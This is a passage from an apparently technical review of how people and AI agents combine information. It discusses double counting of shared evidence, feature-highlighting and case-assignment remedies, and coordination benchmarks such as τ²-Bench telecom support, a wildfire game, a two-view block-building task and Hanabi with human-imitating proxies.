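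In one example, a treatment has a payoff of 3 for severe patients (10% of the total), 1 for mild patients (30%), and −3 for the other 60%, whom it harms. An AI agent identifies the severe patients perfectly but can't tell the other two groups apart.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of the treatment decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Average cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
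| Payoff minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without advice, the doctor investigates because the case might be severe, and so also finds some of the mild patients. Once the AI agent has ruled out a severe case, the doctor can gain at most 1, which is no longer worth the effort of investigating. The mild patients then go untreated, and decision quality falls by 17.6%.

Whether this counts as harm depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The doctor saves more effort than the patients lose in treatment, so a modeller who counts the doctor's effort in the common payoff would approve of the advice. A hospital that judges doctors by their patients' outcomes would not. Chen and colleagues measure effort by the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Under that measure, advice never lowers the payoff once effort is subtracted, but under some others it can lower the payoff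 both before and after the subtraction.

They prove that advice can't make decisions worse in this way when there are only two states. A program that only helps separate ill patients from healthy ones is therefore safe with a rational doctor, whatever the possible treatments. With more states, whenever a harmful signal exists, there is a series of increasingly informative signals, ending with one that reveals everything, along which decisions first get worse and then improve. Making advice easier to understand can also make decisions worse, for the same reason.

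The result is purely theoretical, and it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If people make worse decisions after they start using an AI system, they may be double counting, or they may sensibly be doing less work. Chen and colleagues suggest recording follow-up tests, searches and record reviews as well as final decisions, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Changing what the AI reveals

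One remedy for double counting is to remove the overlap from the AI's report before the human sees it. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. In the example with four test results each, three of them shared, suppose the AI agent leaves out the three that the doctor has already read and reports only the fourth. Its report becomes much less accurate, with an error variance of 4 instead of 1. But the doctor's assumption of independence is now true, and the doctor's error falls from 0.50 to 0.44. A perfect reasoner given the two averages would have an error of 0.47, because averaging mixes the new result with the old ones. The AI agent needs information about which tests the doctor has read, but not about what the doctor concluded from them.

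Another approach is to show people a few facts and no prediction. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* compares two kinds of reader. A *naive* reader takes the highlighted facts at face value, while a *sophisticated* reader also considers why the algorithm selected them. Suppose there are two symptoms, a patient is equally likely to have both, neither, only the first or only the second, and the algorithm can report on only one symptom. If it reports on the first when the patient has both or neither, and on the second otherwise, a sophisticated reader can work out whether the patient has each symptom, while a naive reader learns only about the one reported.

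Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the algorithm may show only one fact. For naive readers, the best rule can be found by trying every allowed set of facts, which takes polynomial time if the maximum number of facts shown is fixed. Rules that suit sophisticated readers can also perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, so the paper recommends designing for naive readers.

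It tests this in a simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader estimates each home's price and other characteristics from the facts shown. An error of 1 means the reader does no better than someone who has seen none of the facts.

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
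| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen facts lead to a smaller error than all 43, and an algorithm that stops when the next fact would mislead the reader reduces the error to 0.13. However, the algorithm chose the facts using each home's market value, which it was not allowed to show. The error of 0.24 when the reader sees all 43 facts comes from the part of the price that those facts can't predict. The algorithm can get below 0.24 only by choosing facts that happen to lead the reader towards a price it already has. A real adviser would have only its own estimate of the price, so its advantage would be smaller. The experiment is stronger evidence for the benefit of fitting the facts to the case than for the benefit of hiding some.

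### Giving each case to one party

The other remedy is to stop asking people to combine information. Agarwal and colleagues designed a rule from their data that uses the AI system's prediction for each patient to assign the diagnosis to the AI system alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. The rule weighs diagnostic quality against the cost of the radiologist's time, and it seldom assigns a case to a radiologist who can see the prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, the best rule would do so for many more cases.

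Assigning each case to one party therefore limits the damage from poor reasoning, but it wastes whatever the other party knew. In the dose example, where the two parties are equally accurate, either alone has an error of 0.50. At r = 0.25, even a doctor who neglects the correlation has an error of only 0.39 with both signals, so assignment would be worse. For this doctor, assignment is better only when r is above 0.75, and there an AI agent that reported only its new evidence would do better still. The example leaves out one advantage of assignment. Some cases are easier for one party than for the other, and the AI system's confidence helps to show which.

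Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to design such rules without modelling how people reason. As Amin and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depends only on the probability implied by the AI's signal. A designer could then measure how often people are right when the AI gives 60%, for example, and compare that with how often the AI is right at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption usually fails when the person's and the AI's signals are dependent, as they are when both read the same X-ray.

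Of the two remedies, assignment has the better evidence, because it rests on decisions by working professionals. The case for changing what the AI reveals rests mostly on theory and simulation, apart from the work of Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong. But the radiology result was calculated from the experiment's data, and the radiologists never worked under the assignment rule. The calculation assumes that they would read assigned cases as they read the cases in the experiment. Radiologists who knew that the easy cases went to the AI could infer that the cases they received were not easy, and might read them differently.

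## Do people and present AI agents combine information well over many steps?

In the radiology experiment, each X-ray was a separate case, so a poor diagnosis never affected what the radiologist saw next. Tests in which each action changes what follows are harder to run, because the human and the AI agent have to work together for many steps. Experimenters need either a lot of people's time or a program that stands in for people. They have made different compromises:

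| Task | Only the human side sees | Only the AI agent sees | Who plays the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support | The phone | The customer database | A language model |
| Wildfire game | Nothing | Nothing | 1,600 people |
| Building from two views | One target view | The other target view | Five people |
| Hanabi (a card game) | The AI agent's cards | The human's cards | Models trained on human games |

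The only large experiment with people gave both parties the same information. The frozen-lake experiments by Natarajan and colleagues divided the information between the two but were much smaller.

### Technical support as a Dec-POMDP

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) models technical support at a phone company as a Dec-POMDP. The AI agent can read and change the company's customer database, and the customer can read and change the settings of a simulated phone. Neither can use the other's tools. At each turn, one of them either uses a tool or sends a message. The reward depends on whether the phone works at the end.

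Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data, and neither the customer nor the AI agent can fix the problem alone. The agent asks what the status bar shows, and the customer reports that airplane mode is on. The customer switches it off but still has no data, because the account also has roaming disabled. The agent finds this in the database and enables roaming, which lets the phone use data abroad.

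Messages don't reduce the reward in this model, so the earlier result about full sharing applies. If the customer reported everything on the phone and followed every instruction, the pair could do as well as a single decision-maker with both sets of tools. That decision-maker could solve essentially every task, because Barres and colleagues generate the tasks by combining known faults and use a program to check that a known series of fixes works. The pooled optimum is therefore close to 100%, whereas most experiments give no indication of the best possible result.

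The customer is also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It follows instructions and doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the phone. Its rule is fixed, so the AI agent faces a single-agent problem.

### How much of the failure comes from coordination?

Barres and colleagues tested four AI models in 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 49% of the phone tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them. It did better on tasks where the customer could only talk, solving 74% in an online shop and 56% at an airline.

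To find out why, they also ran a "no-user" mode in which the AI agent controls the phone as well as the database. This is the single decision-maker's version of the problem. If an agent fails here, it can't blame a partner. The difference between the two modes should then show what it costs to work through someone else:

| AI agent | Guiding a customer | Controlling everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
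| GPT-4.1 | 34% | about 52% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | about 67% | 25 points |

In Barres and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 failed 66% of tasks when it had to guide a customer and about 48% when it controlled everything. For o4-mini, the figures were 58% and about 33%. Most of the shortfall from the pooled optimum therefore remained when there was nobody to coordinate with. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that coordination and communication are a bigger bottleneck than reasoning.

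The difference between the modes probably also overstates how much coordination hurts performance. In the no-user mode, the AI agent received not only a second set of tools but also a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success. The simulated customer also made mistakes. Annotators checked 50 phone conversations and found customer errors in eight, and in three of those the error made the task impossible. Such errors could account for up to 6 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point difference between the modes.

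A third mode gave the AI agent the complete list of fixes but left the customer in control of the phone. Both models did better than in the normal mode, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1. In this mode, the agent no longer has to do most of the reasoning, but it still has to get the customer to carry out the plan.

When a task needed more than seven actions, agents guiding a customer almost never succeeded. The advantage of having the agent control everything also shrank, from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones, because agents failed the long tasks in both modes. In 2025, then, task length was at least as much of an obstacle as divided control.

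Barres and colleagues varied the simulated customer's personality too. The AI agents usually did better with a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones than with a flustered 64-year-old retired librarian. But a customer with no described personality was about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder, which is difficult to explain if the simulated personalities work like real ones. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the knowledge gap between an expert and a novice. A real customer may misread the status bar or describe it in words the agent doesn't expect, while the simulated one gets a clear text report from each tool.

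### Scores in 2026

These results are now out of date. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard lists scores on the phone tasks of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4. An agent working alone can score at most 100%, so in the no-user comparison, having to guide the simulated customer can lower Claude Opus 4.6's score by at most 0.7 points.

High scores on tau2 Telecom don't show that the coordination problem is solved. The tasks have been public since June 2025, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Scores can also depend on which model plays the customer. In January 2026 results on another leaderboard, Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think scored 92.3% when GPT-5.1 played the customer and 65.1% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5.1 as the agent scored about 81% with either customer.

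The 27-point difference is larger than either drop that Barres and colleagues measured between their two modes. In a Dec-POMDP, the expected reward depends on both partners' decision rules, so a leaderboard that lists only one of them omits half of the joint policy. A score of 99% with a cooperative program is weak evidence of the score with an impatient person.

Sierra, the company behind the test, released a successor in March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that the new version corrects some existing tasks and adds two new kinds. In one kind, the AI agent has to search a collection of company documents during the conversation. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) counts 698 documents in the collection and says an average task needs about 19 of them. GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% of these tasks on the first try, and by May GPT-5.5 had raised the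 best score to 37.4%.

The AI agent has trouble using information it already has. When Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents, so they didn't need to search, the best score was still only about 40%. Dividing the information between two parties is therefore probably not the main difficulty here.

The other addition changes the channel between the parties by replacing typed messages with live speech, and keeps the same tasks and tools. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent solved 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. The voice and text agents are different models, so the 18-point gap isn't due only to the noisier channel. The gap still suggests that a near-perfect score in text wouldn't carry over to a phone call.

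### Narrowing a person's choices

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* reports an experiment in which 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game. In the game, a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square, and the other fires may spread to neighbouring squares. The reward is minus the number of squares that catch fire.

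The AI agent, a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games, never gave advice. It scored every burning square, and the system then blocked the squares with low scores. The player had to choose from the rest. The method works as follows:

1. Rescale the AI agent's scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
2. Keep every action whose score is within ε of the best, after adding a small random bonus to all the others.
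3. Let the human choose among the actions that remain.

The human has a free choice when ε is 1, and the AI agent in effect decides alone when ε is 0. The best value of ε therefore does at least as well as the better of these two settings. The open question was whether a value in between would do better.

Players did best with ε around 0.1, earning a reward 29.65% higher than people playing without help and 2.31% higher than the AI agent alone. The 2.31% gain, which is the relevant figure for complementarity, is statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, the experimenters picked the best of about 40 settings using the same games they used to measure the gain. The highest of many noisy averages tends to overstate the true value, so the true gain may be smaller.

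People in the one-shot experiments often failed to recognise when the AI system was right. This design doesn't require them to, because they can't overrule the AI agent when it is confident that an action is bad. The design resembles the product-choice simulation but uses real people.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether a pair can pool private observations. The formal model allows the human to see more than the AI agent, but in the game the agent received the full state. Any gain over the agent came from the human's judgement about squares that the agent had scored almost equally, and a perfect player who saw the full state would not have needed a partner.

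A small example shows what might happen if the human had information that the AI agent lacked. Suppose the agent expects to save 5 squares by putting out fire A, 4.8 by putting out B and 1 by putting out C. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.95 and 0, so with ε at 0.1 (and ignoring the random bonus) the human can choose A or B. If only the human knows that B threatens a cabin worth 2 squares, they choose B, and the pair gains 6.8 instead of 5. If instead C threatens a cabin worth 5 squares, putting out C would be worth 6, but the human can't choose it. Narrowing the choices therefore lets the human use private information to choose between actions with similar scores, but prevents them from using it when it is most valuable, to choose an action the agent has wrongly scored far below the others.

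A larger ε would let the human reach C but cause more mistakes elsewhere. The system uses one ε for every situation, and the paper suggests that varying it could improve the results. The paper also provides a learning algorithm for finding a good ε with fewer games. The algorithm relies on a proof that the average reward changes only gradually with ε, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values.

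### Building from two views

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) divides the goal itself between a person and a robot arm. They stand on opposite sides of a small workspace and take turns placing coloured blocks. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side, and the structure has to match both pictures. They can talk, and both see every move. This is like an assistance game in which each party knows half of what the payoff depends on.

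All the private information is in the two pictures, so the robot needs a belief about the human's picture. If b(g) is the probability that the human has picture g, and e is what the human has just done or said, Bayes' rule gives

b′(g) ∝ q(e | g) × b(g)

where q(e | g) is the probability that someone with picture g would do or say e. An exact calculation of q would mean solving a separate planning problem for every possible picture. Mangalindan and colleagues use a language model instead. For each picture, it lists moves that a person with that picture might make, and then rates how well the person's actual moves fit.

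Suppose there are four possible pictures, as in the experiment, and the robot's belief in each starts at 25%. If a move has a probability of 60% under the true picture and 20% under each of the others, the robot's belief in the true picture rises to 50%. A second move with the same probabilities raises it to 75%.

The published method may produce overconfident beliefs. At each update, the language model rates the whole history of the human's moves, but Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the new evidence. If the robot multiplies this rating into a belief that already reflects the first move, it counts that move twice. In the example, the belief after two moves would be 90% instead of 75%. This is the same error a doctor makes by double counting shared evidence, though it would do little harm in a task with only two updates.

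Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot:

| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a belief about the human's picture | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

With only five participants, a difference of 1.2 steps is weak evidence that the belief helps. The third robot's failure is more striking, because four people gave up in frustration. In simulations, two copies of its trained policy finished every time, in five steps on average. The copies had learned to work with each other, but people and the language-model robot could not work with them. When paired with the language model, the trained policy failed in all ten simulated attempts.

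The simulations also suggest that the people did much of the coordinating. Two language-model robots finished only 60% of the time and took 12 steps on average, but a person paired with one always finished, in about half as many steps. Mangalindan and colleagues don't report how many steps a builder who saw both pictures would need. If the trained pair's five steps are a rough guide, 5.2 steps would leave little room for improvement, but the simulated goals may have been easier.

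### Hanabi with models of human players

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in the right order and can give only a limited number of hints. The highest score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets zero. If the players have a convention, a hint can convey more than its literal meaning, so "this card is red" might also mean "play it now". Because every move can carry a message, Hanabi tests signalling more directly than the phone or building tasks, where the parties can simply explain what they mean.

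Two programs that train together can invent their own conventions and play Hanabi almost perfectly. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite an average score of 24.61 for one such method. To test whether AI agents can play with partners who use human conventions, they built "human proxies", programs that imitate people. They trained networks to predict the moves in 101,096 two-player games from a Hanabi website. Pure imitation broke down in unfamiliar positions, so they improved the networks through further play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. In games not used for training, the finished two-player proxies predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time.

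These are the average scores in two-player games when different partners play with the proxies:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Another human proxy | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning, a method designed for unfamiliar partners | 21.04 |
| Agent trained alongside an imitation of human players | 19.41 |
| Agent trained only with copies of itself | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the human conventions | 9.91 |
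| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 5.43 |

The best AI agent used no human data. The third-place agent learned from the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released for the challenge, and they conclude that existing methods make poor use of small amounts of human data.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. Its median score was zero even with the conventions, so it lost at least half its games outright. Its average was 9.91, so the remaining games must have averaged nearly 20 or more, which means the pair either understood each other fairly well or failed completely. With three players, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.62, slightly better than the other AI agents in the challenge, but that comparison did not include off-belief learning. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, and its scores are weak evidence about the much stronger language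 models of 2026.

Players who could see every card could not average more than 25 points in Hanabi, so the pair that used off-belief learning fell at most 3.96 points short of the pooled optimum. The true shortfall is smaller, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible.

The proxies are a narrow sample of human behaviour. They imitate players from one website who share a written set of conventions that many Hanabi players have never heard of. A proxy reacts to its partner's earlier moves in the same game but, unlike a person, doesn't learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games with real people to future work.
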